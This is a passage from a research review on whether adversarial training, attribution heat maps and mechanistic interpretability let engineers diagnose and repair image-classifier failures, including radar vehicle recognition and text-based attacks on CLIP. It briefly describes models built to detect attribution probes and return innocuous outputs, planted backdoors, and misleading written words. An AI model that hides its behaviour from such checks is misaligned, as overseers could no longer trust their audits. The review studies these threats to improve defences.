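The argument that robust models will use features people can see is weaker. Tsipras and colleagues reason that Δ normally contains changes too small to affect human judgement, so a model that ignores them resembles human vision in that respect and should tend to use similar features. But the algebra only shows that robust training favours features that are strong compared with ε, and these may be irrelevant. If most of the tanks in a training set stood on snow, a large white area would be a strong feature,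 and training against tiny pixel changes would not discourage the model from using it.

### Gradients that resemble the object

A gradient has a value for every pixel, so Tsipras and colleagues could display gradients as pictures for networks trained on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like static, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object. The researchers called their work on gradients "only exploratory". They also let an attack make much larger changes than the training had covered. Images altered to attack an adversarially trained network often looked to people like members of another class, while those altered to attack an ordinary network looked like noisy copies of the original.

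Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, defined an image's representation as the activations of the network's second-to-last layer. They then searched for a change to one photograph that would give it the same representation as another. For an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the search succeeded with a photograph that still looked almost exactly like the first, so two very different pictures could have nearly the same representation. For the adversarially trained version, the search turned the first photograph into something that resembled the second.

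They also measured how closely the representations could match when the search had to stay near the first photograph. They found no close match for the robust network until they allowed changes much larger than those in its training. Most of their other evidence is visual. For example, altering images to raise a single entry in the representation produced recognisable patterns for the robust network and mostly meaningless ones for the ordinary network.

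Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, proposed a number for the resemblance between an image x and the gradient g of the winning class's score:

α = |x · g| / ‖g‖

The value α is high when the gradient looks like the image or its negative. In a linear two-class model with no constant term, α equals the distance from the image to the decision boundary, so more robustness means more resemblance. Experiments tested how far this holds for neural networks, using 16 trained on handwritten digits and seven trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The networks' robustness was varied by penalizing large gradients rather than by adversarial training.

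The more robust networks had a higher median α, although for digits the rise levelled off. Within a single ImageNet network, however, an image's α had no visible correlation with how hard the image was to attack. So an engineer investigating one misclassified photograph could not use the clarity of its gradient to judge how fragile the model's decision was.

In *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer an explanation of why robustness makes gradients clearer. Realistic pictures make up a tiny part of all possible arrangements of pixels. A small change to a photograph can produce another realistic photograph or something unrealistic, as adding static does. They proved that, for very small random changes, a model that is relatively insensitive to the unrealistic kind must have gradients that point mostly towards realistic images, and that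 the converse holds. For example, a model that ignores static has little static in its gradient.

They also suggest that gradients make sense to people when they highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. In the tank example, the snow would be one of those parts, because it predicts the label in that training set. A clear gradient might then reveal that the model relies on snow, which would be useful to know, but the adversarial training would not have stopped the model from relying on it.

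### Does a clearer gradient describe the model better?

A sharp picture can still misrepresent the model. In *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019) note that some earlier visualisation methods produced sharp images largely by recovering the input, regardless of the network's decision. They used a test that did not depend on visual judgement. They ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by the gradient, blanked out the top 10%, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. They repeated this with larger fractions, up to 90%. If the ranking had identified the important pixels, accuracy should have fallen further than after random blanking. They also ran the test with the lowest-ranked pixels blanked out, which should have reduced accuracy less than random blanking.

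Networks trained against stronger attacks generally had gradients that scored better on both tests. The exception was the plain gradient in the companion test, when training limited the total change to an image rather than the change to each pixel. These scores are better evidence than a set of pictures, but the tests measure the accuracy of a newly trained network, so they show that the highlighted pixels contain information about the label. The original network may have used only some of that information.

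In *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?*, Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues (2022) tested whether the benefit extends beyond gradients. They applied nine feature-attribution methods to 12 networks. These methods score how much each part of an input contributed to the output, and one test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel fell inside a box that people had drawn around the object. Robust networks did significantly better than ordinary ones with gradient-based methods, but there was no significant difference with methods that use a late layer's activations or that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. Part of the apparent gain in understanding may therefore arise because gradient-based methods suit robust networks better.

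Moshe, Fidel and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Interpretability via Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, compared adversarial training with a penalty on how much random noise in the input changes a network's activations. They tested two network designs on photographs from ten classes. The last column below measures faithfulness, meaning whether removing the features that an attribution method marked as important lowers the model's score. Higher values are better.

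| Network and training | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet10, ordinary | 97% | 0% | −0.22 |
| PreResNet10, noise penalty | 90% | 49% | 0.46 |
| PreResNet10, adversarial | 79% | 58% | 0.42 |
| VGG19, ordinary | 96% | 2% | −0.18 |
| VGG19, noise penalty | 93% | 13% | −0.08 |
| VGG19, adversarial | 94% | 42% | −0.22 |

Both kinds of training greatly improved faithfulness with PreResNet10, but with VGG19, adversarial training produced by far the most robust network and the least faithful explanations. Moshe and colleagues still conclude that robust models are more interpretable, partly because these models' explanations were simpler and changed less when the input changed slightly. But faithfulness matters more than simplicity to someone looking for the cause of a failure.

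Clear gradients also appear in models that are easy to fool. Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 against changes of one, two, four or eight brightness levels out of 255. The network trained against one-level changes classified 90.95% of normal pictures correctly, slightly more than an ordinary network. An eight-level attack cut its accuracy to 4.53%, compared with 47.37% for the network trained against changes of that size. Yet the gradients of the one-level network also followed the outlines of the objects. The researchers judged this by eye, but a military buyer could easily do the same and mistake clear gradients for a sign that a model is safe.

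More robust networks were not always better at locating objects either. In a test with photographs of birds, an ordinary network located the bird correctly in 60% of cases, compared with 78% for the network with the lightest adversarial training and 70% for the one with the strongest.

### Can people interpret the units?

In this line of research, a unit is usually one channel of a layer, and each channel applies the same small filter across the whole image. If people could tell what each unit responds to, an engineer might be able to trace a failure through the network step by step.

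*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people can do this. Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then had to pick which of two new photographs activated it strongly. Guessing would give a score of 50%. The 18 reference images were real photographs in one version of the task, and in the other they were generated by starting from noise and following the gradient of the unit's activation. The study covered nine models and 767 units. Over 1,900 people gave more than 130,000 responses, and the analysis used the 76,000 that passed quality checks.

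The models included an ordinary ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of it. With synthetic reference images, people did substantially better on the adversarially trained version than on the ordinary one, and better than on any other model except GoogLeNet, a much older network. With real photographs, people scored about 80% on every model, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. Real photographs helped people far more than synthetic images did, even for the adversarially trained model.

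If adversarial training had made the units themselves much more meaningful, people should have done clearly better with real photographs too. A simpler explanation is that the synthetic images are made by following the network's gradients, which tends to produce adversarial patterns in an ordinary network and fewer of them in a robust one. The comparison therefore supports the claim about clearer gradients more than the claim about more meaningful units. The units may still have improved slightly, since the researchers planned the study to detect differences of about ten percentage points.

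The 80% also comes from an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs were among the most and least activating in the collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task with slightly less extreme photographs for the ordinary ResNet-50 and a version trained on far more data. Scores fell sharply with real reference images and almost to chance with synthetic ones. They did not run the harder task on the robust model, so its advantage may not extend to ordinary photographs. Most drone images would not activate a given unit to either extreme.

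The task also assumes that each unit stands for one feature. If a network spreads its features over many units, adversarial training could tidy up the features, as it did in Gorton and Lewis's toy networks, without making single units easier to interpret.

### What it costs, and which changes it covers

Adversarial training can make a network less accurate on normal photographs. In the comparison by Nourelahi and colleagues, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under attack from 0.35% to 36.11% but lowered its accuracy on normal photographs from 76.15% to 56.25%. A larger network, DenseNet-161, lost 11 percentage points on normal photographs. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off between clarity and accuracy. With the same exception as before, the networks whose gradients scored best were the least accurate.

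Tsipras and colleagues built an artificial task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. They proved that any classifier that is right at least 99% of the time on normal inputs can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, however much data it has. Nobody knows whether military imagery is like that. In their experiments, though, adversarial training improved normal accuracy when training examples were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits. This could matter to armed forces with few pictures of an adversary's newest vehicles, although the effect was weaker for photographs.

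Training on a mixture of normal and adversarial images may avoid much of the loss in accuracy on normal images. In tests by Nourelahi and colleagues, two ResNet-50 networks trained this way were about 77% accurate on normal images and around 70% accurate under attack. The attack took only seven steps, so a more thorough one might lower accuracy further. The attribution maps of these networks were no better than those of the networks trained only on adversarial images.

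Before adversarial training, an engineer has to choose Δ, the set of image changes the model should withstand. Most research limits how much the pixels can change, which leaves out rotating, shifting or smoothly bending the picture. The usual Δ also leaves out an adversary hanging netting over a vehicle, which changes some pixels a lot and the rest not at all.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, show that the benefit of adversarial training can be narrow. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should influence the others. Developers now build such networks into systems that combine vision with language or robot control. The researchers trained one further on either blurred or noisy photographs. They call this adversarial, although they did not search for the worst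 change to each image. The best version raised accuracy on new blurred photographs from 64.9% to 75.3%, with little or no effect on clear ones. Training on either blur or noise did not help with the other.

The researchers then looked for the cause of the improvement. Using sparse autoencoders on the second-to-last layer, they compared the features active for a photograph with those active for its blurred copy. If the network had learned features that survive blurring, the two sets should have become more alike, but they were about as similar as before the extra training. The retrained networks reached the correct answer in earlier layers, and the researchers suspect a mechanism in the middle or late layers, but they did not isolate one. They had repaired part of a weakness without learning what the repair changed, whereas radar engineers who replaced conical scan with monopulse knew which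 mechanism they had removed.

### Can people explain the failures?

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, defines a measure that comes close to what a military engineer needs:

debugging utility = P(error fixed, with the explanation) − P(error fixed, without it)

P stands for probability. If engineers repaired 50 of 100 errors with explanations and 40 of 100 similar errors without them, the debugging utility would be 0.1. None of the experiments above measured this for a robust model and its normally trained counterpart. Zimmermann and colleagues came closest, because they had participants predict the activation of one unit in the network, though not the network's wrong answers.

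Other research tries to make explanations more stable. *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (2025), a replication study, supports a method for keeping a vision transformer's explanations steady when an attacker alters the input. Stable explanations make it harder for the attacker to disguise what happened, but they can still be wrong.

Robust models may be easier to understand. When Aggarwal and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained networks with changes of up to 32 brightness levels, images of trucks began to look like cars, and images of frogs like deer. An engineer might use a series of such images to work out which parts of a truck's appearance the model depends on. The engineer could then predict that covering or reshaping those parts would cause an error, and test the prediction on a real truck.

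However, those changes were four times as large as any used in training, and robust networks also fail under smaller ones. The network trained against changes of eight levels still misclassified more than half of the pictures when an attack stayed within that limit. None of these studies tested whether people could explain those errors. To find out, researchers could give engineers a set of failures from a robust classifier and another from an otherwise identical classifier trained in the ordinary way, and count how many of each they repaired.

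## Can feature attribution show why a model failed?

When a classifier labels a truck as a tank, an engineer will probably want to know which part of the image led to the error. Feature-attribution methods score each pixel or region, and programs usually display the scores as a heat map over the image. These methods are quick and, unlike adversarial training, do not change the model.

### Three ways to divide up a score

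Let S(x) be the score that a model gives to one label, such as "tank", for an image x. The simplest method is the gradient map, which gives pixel j the value

∂S/∂x_j

A pixel's gradient compares the image only with a copy in which that pixel is slightly brighter, which can mislead when the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises with the brightness of one patch until the brightness reaches 1, and then stays flat. At a brightness of 2 the gradient is zero, even though blacking out the patch would reduce the score to zero.

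Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the image with a chosen reference image x̄, called the baseline, which is often completely black. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the difference between the two:

IG_j = (x_j − x̄_j) ∫₀¹ [∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄)) / ∂x_j] dα

Here α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. In the example, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so it averages ½. The patch therefore receives 2 × ½ = 1, which is its whole effect.

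Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For images, the players are the parts of the picture. The value of part i is

φ_i = Σ_T [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T) ]

where n is the number of parts and the sum runs over every group T that leaves out part i. The number of parts in the group is |T|, and v(T) is the model's score when only those parts keep their original pixels and the baseline fills the rest. In words, φ_i is the average amount that part i adds to the score, over every order in which someone could put the parts back.

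With two parts there are only two orders. Suppose an engineer splits a picture into vehicle and background and obtains these tank scores:

| Original parts kept | Black baseline | Noise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 2 |
| Vehicle only | 5 | 7 |
| Background only | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 9 | 9 |

With the black baseline, the vehicle adds 5 − 1 = 4 if it goes in first and 9 − 4 = 5 if it goes in second, so its Shapley value is the average, 4.5. The background adds 3 or 4, so its value is 3.5. The two values sum to 8, the full rise from 1 to 9. With the noise baseline, the vehicle's value is 5.5 and the background's is 1.5, so the background's share of the total falls from 44% to 21%.

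Both columns use the same model and picture, but the two results mean different things, and an engineer can't interpret either without knowing the baseline. Each of the three methods describes only one output for one image, relative to some reference, rather than the model in general.

### The ground around the vehicle

Synthetic aperture radar makes pictures of the ground from echoes collected by a moving radar. MSTAR, a public collection of these pictures from the 1990s, shows ten types of vehicle, including T-62 and T-72 tanks. Researchers usually train classifiers on pictures taken at a downward angle of 17 degrees and test them on pictures taken at 15 degrees, where accuracy is now about 99%. But the radar often recorded all the pictures of one vehicle type against the same ground, so the echoes from the ground, called clutter, can reveal the type of vehicle.

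Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used Shapley values to measure how much eight classifiers relied on clutter. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter, and used faint noise as the baseline because black pixels would hardly change the already dark shadow. Clutter's share of the contribution ranged from 27% to 50% across the classifiers. It was highest for ConvNeXt-Tiny, where the vehicle contributed only 27%. ConvNeXt-Tiny also had the highest test accuracy, at 98.2%, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have chosen it.

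Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, instead masked parts of the test pictures given to a trained classifier. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 33% when they blacked out the clutter and to 27% when they blacked out the vehicle, according to Peng, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment*. Some of the drop to 33% may have occurred because a vehicle surrounded by black is unlike anything in the training data.

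In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) avoided this problem by training new networks on each kind of masked picture. In one test on MSTAR, the pictures showed only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide around a blank square, yet the networks identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time. This shows how much information the ground contains about the vehicle, but not how much an ordinary classifier uses that information. Shaya ran the same tests on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five scenes.

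| Test pictures | Whole picture | Vehicle removed | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes as training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In new scenes, networks given only the vehicle were eight percentage points more accurate than those that also saw the background. Pretraining on more radar data did not stop networks from relying on the background. SARATR-X, which was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, identified vehicles missing from the images with 79.2% accuracy on MSTAR, higher than Shaya's main network.

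The last row of the table also shows that clutter explains little of the failure. The networks in that test scored 96.8% on held-out pictures from their training scenes. Changing the scene lowered their accuracy by 74 points, and removing the background recovered only eight. Some of the remaining loss may come from ground inside the "vehicle only" square, which was 80 pixels wide, while a typical vehicle took up about 45. Even so, an engineer who stopped after finding the clutter problem, though it was real, would probably have missed a larger fault.

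### From a clutter score to a repair

A large share for clutter does not show what it is about the clutter that matters. Li, Yang and colleagues suspected the contrast between vehicle and ground, which they measured in decibels as

SCR = 20 log₁₀ (average vehicle brightness / average clutter brightness)

Each type of vehicle had its own typical ratio of vehicle brightness to clutter brightness, which was nearly the same in the training and test pictures. The researchers brightened or dimmed the clutter in each picture so that the ratio took a random value within a range of three decibels, whatever the vehicle. Clutter's share of the attribution fell, which is good evidence that the ratio was one of the reasons the networks relied on clutter. Clutter still mattered in the larger networks, probably because changing its brightness leaves the texture of the ground intact.

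Peng and colleagues tried to fix this by making a copy of each training picture with noise or blank pixels in place of the clutter. They then trained the network to classify both versions correctly, with a penalty whenever its internal features differed between the two. To test the result, they moved the vehicles onto real ground that was recorded by the same radar but was not in the training data.

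Before the repair, clutter's share in six networks was 24% to 44%, and the change of ground cut their accuracy by 48 to 73 percentage points. After the repair, clutter's share was below 10% and the accuracy loss was below five points. Accuracy on the original test pictures fell by at most 1.3 points. Cropping the picture closer to the vehicle is a simpler remedy, but it reduces the reliance on clutter without removing it, according to *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023).

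This case does fairly well on the four tests. Researchers located a cause, used it to predict failures on unfamiliar ground, and repaired most of the weakness. They also know something about the weakness that remains, because three of the six repaired networks still lost between 17 and 22 points when the clutter was three decibels brighter relative to the vehicle. But researchers did not discover the problem through attribution. Shaya notes that Schumacher and colleagues had shown in 2004 and 2005 that recognition methods were exploiting MSTAR's clutter. Li, Yang and colleagues already knew which regions to compare, and used Shapley values to measure how much each network relied on clutter.

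Masking can also show which parts of a vehicle matter to a classifier. Belloni and colleagues rotated the pictures so that every vehicle faced the same way, moved a small black square across them and recorded the classifier's accuracy at each position. The top of the vehicle and the sides facing the radar contributed most to accuracy. An engineer could use this result to predict that covering a tank's turret with radar-absorbing material would cause errors, then test the prediction on a real tank.

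### Does the map depend on the model?

A heat map that outlines a tank may reveal little about the model, because a simple edge-detection program would also outline the tank without using the model. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two checks for this problem. The first replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputes the map at each step. The second compares a normal network's maps with those of a network trained on shuffled labels, which can only memorise its training pictures. If a map hardly changes in these checks, it cannot reveal much about what the network learned.

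Plain gradients passed both checks. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same map however many layers the researchers randomised. With integrated gradients, the signs of the scores changed quickly, but the outline of a bird was still visible after several layers had been randomised. This method multiplies gradients by the difference between the picture and the baseline, so the object's shape remains in the map. Someone judging by eye could therefore accept a map from a network that had learned nothing useful.

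*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued that the choice of task can distort the results of these checks. It used pictures with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object and also passed the check. The checks may therefore be too weak to rank the methods, and passing them does not prove that a map is correct.

A harder test is to plant a known fault and see whether the maps reveal it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network on pictures that showed every bird against the sky and every dog in front of bamboo. The network could tell empty sky from empty bamboo with 97% accuracy, and the attribution methods highlighted the backgrounds. The researchers then trained another network with 10% of the labels wrong. The map for a mislabelled picture looked much the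 same whether the network had trained on the right label or the wrong one. Heat maps can point to a region of a picture, but finding bad labels requires methods that trace a model's behaviour back to its training data.

They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers and rate, from 1 to 5, whether a company should sell each model. Most participants noticed that the maps for the model that relied on backgrounds highlighted the wrong thing, but some still recommended it. Its median rating was 2 or 3, depending on the method. Participants rejected the model trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see its wrong answers.

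### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

The testers could at least see the sky and the bamboo in the pictures. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied what happens when people do not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a shortcut (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to pictures from other classes changed its answer to the shortcut's class more than 85% of the time.

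When a picture contained the tag, the maps from faulty networks highlighted it. The blur was hard to detect, even for someone looking for it. The maps also produced false alarms, often highlighting the tag for sound networks that did not use it.

When pictures lacked the tag, the attribution maps gave the researchers no clear warning of the fault. For three of the four attribution methods, the faulty and sound networks' maps of these pictures had similarity scores between 0.32 and 0.42, which the researchers' rule of thumb rates as weak or borderline. The maps did differ, but an engineer with only one model has no sound network to compare it with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another way to score explanations when the shortcut is unknown, and argued that some kinds of explanation may be effective after all.

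The same researchers asked 200 people whether they would recommend a model for use, again on a scale from 1 to 5. Those who did not know about the shortcut gave the faulty network a median rating of 4 with no explanation and 3 with heat maps. The maps made them a little more cautious but did not lead them to reject it. People who were told about possible shortcuts still gave it a median of 3 with heat maps. Only a method that tests the model's sensitivity to a named concept lowered the rating to 2.

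Looking at many maps together may work better. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combined heat maps from many pictures and ranked recognisable segments, such as eyes, by importance. In one test, which put a watermark on a growing share of zebra pictures, the combined scores began to show clearly that the network was using the watermark when about 15% of the pictures had one. At that point the network was still relying on real features too. In another test, the method found that a network trained on less biased pictures of people diving and fishing still relied heavily on the background, though the less biased data should have helped. But a ranking of segments can reveal only causes that coincide with a segment.

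### What a score leaves open

Suppose two models each take a single input, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the case an engineer is investigating. As the input increases from 0 to 1, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 3, while model B's rises from 0 to 4 at the halfway point and then falls to 3. Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give the input a score of 3 in both models, because their attributions must add up to the difference in the model's score between the baseline and the actual case. A slight further increase in the input would raise A's score and lower B's, but the engineer cannot tell from the attribution which of the two models they are investigating.

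Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this. Their theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. Complete means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Linear means that if a model only adds up separate contributions from its inputs, each input's score depends on its own contribution alone. Suppose an engineer uses such scores to decide between two ways the model might respond to a change near the image. Then

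specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the chance of detecting a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of ruling it out when it is absent, both for the least favourable model. A coin toss achieves the same result.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the range of changes the engineer is asking about, as an all-black image normally does. It also assumes that the family of possible models is flexible enough to behave in any chosen way near the image and follow straight segments elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size are this flexible.

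The theorem shows that misleading models exist, but not that training produces them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested trained networks on eight standard datasets. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used program that approximates Shapley values, performed close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of numbers, but every method was close to guessing on images. The image tests measured the importance of single pixels, which seldom matter much on their own. Questions about a whole region, such as the clutter in a radar picture, may be easier to answer in practice, although the theorem also applies to groups of inputs.

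The Shapley values that Li, Yang and colleagues used are also complete and linear. A clutter share of 50% therefore does not guarantee that changing the ground would change the classifier's output. Peng and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they swapped the ground and counted the errors.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test. For a single input, the chance of detecting that the model depends on it is at least

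1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is how far the input may move, ε is the smallest change in output worth detecting, L is the fastest rate at which the output can change, and n is the number of times the engineer runs the model. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs give a 92% chance. For ten inputs that may change together, the number rises to about 20,000. Testing a few regions is therefore much cheaper than testing every combination of pixels. It also requires only the model's outputs, so an army could do it even if the supplier kept the weights secret.

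Attributions may also change when a network is retrained, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information and two equally accurate networks may rely on different ones. If they do, a ranking of pixels that stays the same for both networks must be wrong about at least one of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs overlap in this way, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable and complete, meaning that it puts every pair of inputs in order. The result does not prevent an engineer from ranking the inputs of one particular model correctly, but it is a reason to repeat the analysis after every retraining. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) object more broadly in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that attribution shows what an output is sensitive to, not how the network computes it.

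An adversary can also exploit this gap between the score and the model. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues cited four studies that had manipulated attributions, including one by Slack and colleagues that fooled SHAP and LIME, another common method. Both methods run the model on altered copies of an input, many of which don't look like real data. A dishonest supplier could build a model that detects these copies and gives innocuous outputs for them. Other researchers have manipulated attribution maps by changing the input, so someone attacking a classifier could also try to mislead the investigation that follows.

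### What DARPA measured

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran an Explainable AI programme from 2017 to 2021. Turek, the programme's manager, reports in the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)* that its studies involved about 12,700 people. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through the experiments, and the rest took part unsupervised, for example online.

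People preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough that people needed help. They were most useful when the system was wrong, especially in unusual cases, which is encouraging for investigating failures. But interpreting an explanation takes effort, which could make people perform worse. The slides do not give the size of these effects. They also cover many kinds of explanation, so they provide little evidence about heat maps in particular.

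The programme also produced some results closer to debugging. Guided Zoom corrected some of a classifier's mistakes by comparing the evidence behind each decision with the evidence the classifier had relied on in training. This raised accuracy on pictures of similar-looking aircraft from 87.5% to 88.9%. Another team built a tool for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model and switches on with a chosen trigger. As of September 2020, a person using the tool outperformed automated detectors. The person used it to construct possible triggers and then tested them on the model, so the evidence again came from an experiment.

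The field has no agreed way to measure whether explanations work. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports that researchers at a 2025 seminar were still calling for standard measures and reusable experiments.

### Suspected and unsuspected causes

Attribution is most reliable when an engineer already suspects something that can be marked in the picture. An engineer who suspects that a classifier recognises tanks by the snow around them should compute attribution scores for the label "tank" on pictures that contain snow. Adebayo and colleagues give this advice for any visible shortcut. Because attribution maps can raise false alarms, the engineer should then test the classifier on pictures of tanks on grass and other vehicles on snow. If it labels the other vehicles as tanks but not the tanks themselves, this confirms that it relies on the snow.

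Attribution can also reveal an unsuspected cause if it is visible, occupies a recognisable region and appears in the images examined. It would probably have revealed the clutter in MSTAR. Shaya describes a study by Heiligers and Huizing in which heat maps showed a classifier relying on clutter for six of the ten vehicle types. But those maps could not have shown whether the contrast or the texture of the ground was responsible. Li, Yang and colleagues had to alter the contrast to find out.

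Other causes of failure, such as gaps in the training data, are not located in any part of the picture. Shaya also trained networks on radar images of vehicles taken from some downward angles and tested them on images from other angles, keeping the amount of training data constant. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Accuracy was even lower for a few vehicle types when they lacked training images from the test angle but most other types had them. At a gap of 45 degrees, it was 9.0% for those few types, compared with 22.4% when no type had such images, mostly because the networks mistook these vehicles for the types that had them.

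An army could easily lack training pictures of an adversary's newest vehicle from some angles. If the model misclassified a picture taken from one of those angles, a heat map would highlight parts of the vehicle or the ground, but it would not show that the training set lacked similar views. An engineer who had the figures for each angle could expect the error before the aircraft took off.

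## Has anyone traced a vulnerability to its mechanism and repaired it?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal components and computations that produce a model's behaviour. Researchers aim to explain what feature attribution cannot, so that engineers can test a suspected cause directly, as radar engineers did with conical scan.

Researchers have come closest to tracing a vulnerability to its mechanism and repairing it in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text and can be misled by a word written in the picture. Others have used the internal features of image classifiers to predict new mistakes. The Go program KataGo has been much harder to repair, although its defenders know what kind of position it misjudges.

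### A word on a sticky note

OpenAI trained CLIP on a huge collection of pictures and captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for text. Training brought the lists for matching pictures and captions close together. To classify a picture, a user supplies possible labels, and CLIP picks the one whose list is closest to the picture's. Developers have since adapted CLIP for medical images, content moderation and remote sensing, which includes satellite pictures.

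In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined individual units of CLIP by looking at the real and artificial pictures that activated each one most strongly. Many units responded to an idea in whatever form it appeared. One responded to a picture of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and dollar signs, and OpenAI reported that activating this unit could make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten words in ordinary photographs often fooled the model too.

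The researchers predicted a failure in CLIP from something they knew about how it reached its answers. According to the paper's credits, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read. When the team discovered that CLIP was using text to classify pictures, Radford proposed studying attacks that used written words, and Chelsea Voss then confirmed that they worked.

Their catalogue of units was still far from a full explanation. CLIP could often recognise that a photograph came from San Francisco, but the team found no unit for the city and suspected that CLIP stored this information in a more complicated way. An engineer who knows that a unit responds to both a thing and its name also still does not know how the written word reaches that unit, or where to block it.

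### How researchers found the heads that carry text

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for that route in versions of CLIP that use a vision transformer. This network represents each patch of the picture as a list of numbers called a token. It also has a summary token that belongs to no patch. In each layer, components called attention heads collect information from the patches and add it to the summary token. Each head calculates its own weighting of how much to take from each patch. CLIP compares the final summary token with the text labels.

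They first looked for where in the network information about the printed word appears. They took photographs from 100 classes and printed the name of a wrong class at a random place on each. For every layer, they trained two simple classifiers on the summary token, one to name the object and one to name the printed word. Information about the object built up gradually from layer to layer. Information about the word was scarce in the early layers but rose sharply in the second half of the network, and by the last layer the classifier could name the word more than 99% of the time. The attention layers added this information, while the other layers tended to reduce it, so they could focus their search on attention heads.

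The next step was to score each head. The team added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs that had contained little or none, and measured how much of each head's attention went there:

score = Σ (attention to patches with text) / (attention to all patches)

Each head's score is a sum over the photographs. If a head gives a total weight of 0.3 to the patches with text and 0.1 to all the others, that photograph adds 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75 to its score. A few heads scored far above the rest, all in the second half of the network. The word became easy to read from the summary token only after the layers that contained these heads.

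A head that always favours the bottom of a picture would also get a high score, so Hufe and colleagues tested the heads by disabling them. Starting with the highest-scoring head, they set each head's contribution to the summary token to zero and kept the head disabled if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading words. They stopped when accuracy on normal pictures had fallen by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row had failed to help. They disabled eight of 144 heads in the smallest model and between 24 and 29 in each of the others, which was never more than about a tenth of a model's heads.

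They also varied the heads' behaviour gradually. A head can direct part of its attention to the summary token itself, which leaves less for the picture. When the researchers increased that part in the chosen heads, the written word influenced the answer less, and when they reduced it, the word influenced the answer more, which is the kind of evidence that radar engineers had. In one example, which used a picture of a firearm with the word "banana" on it, the probability of "firearm" rose from 3.2% to 75.4%.

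### What disabling the heads achieved

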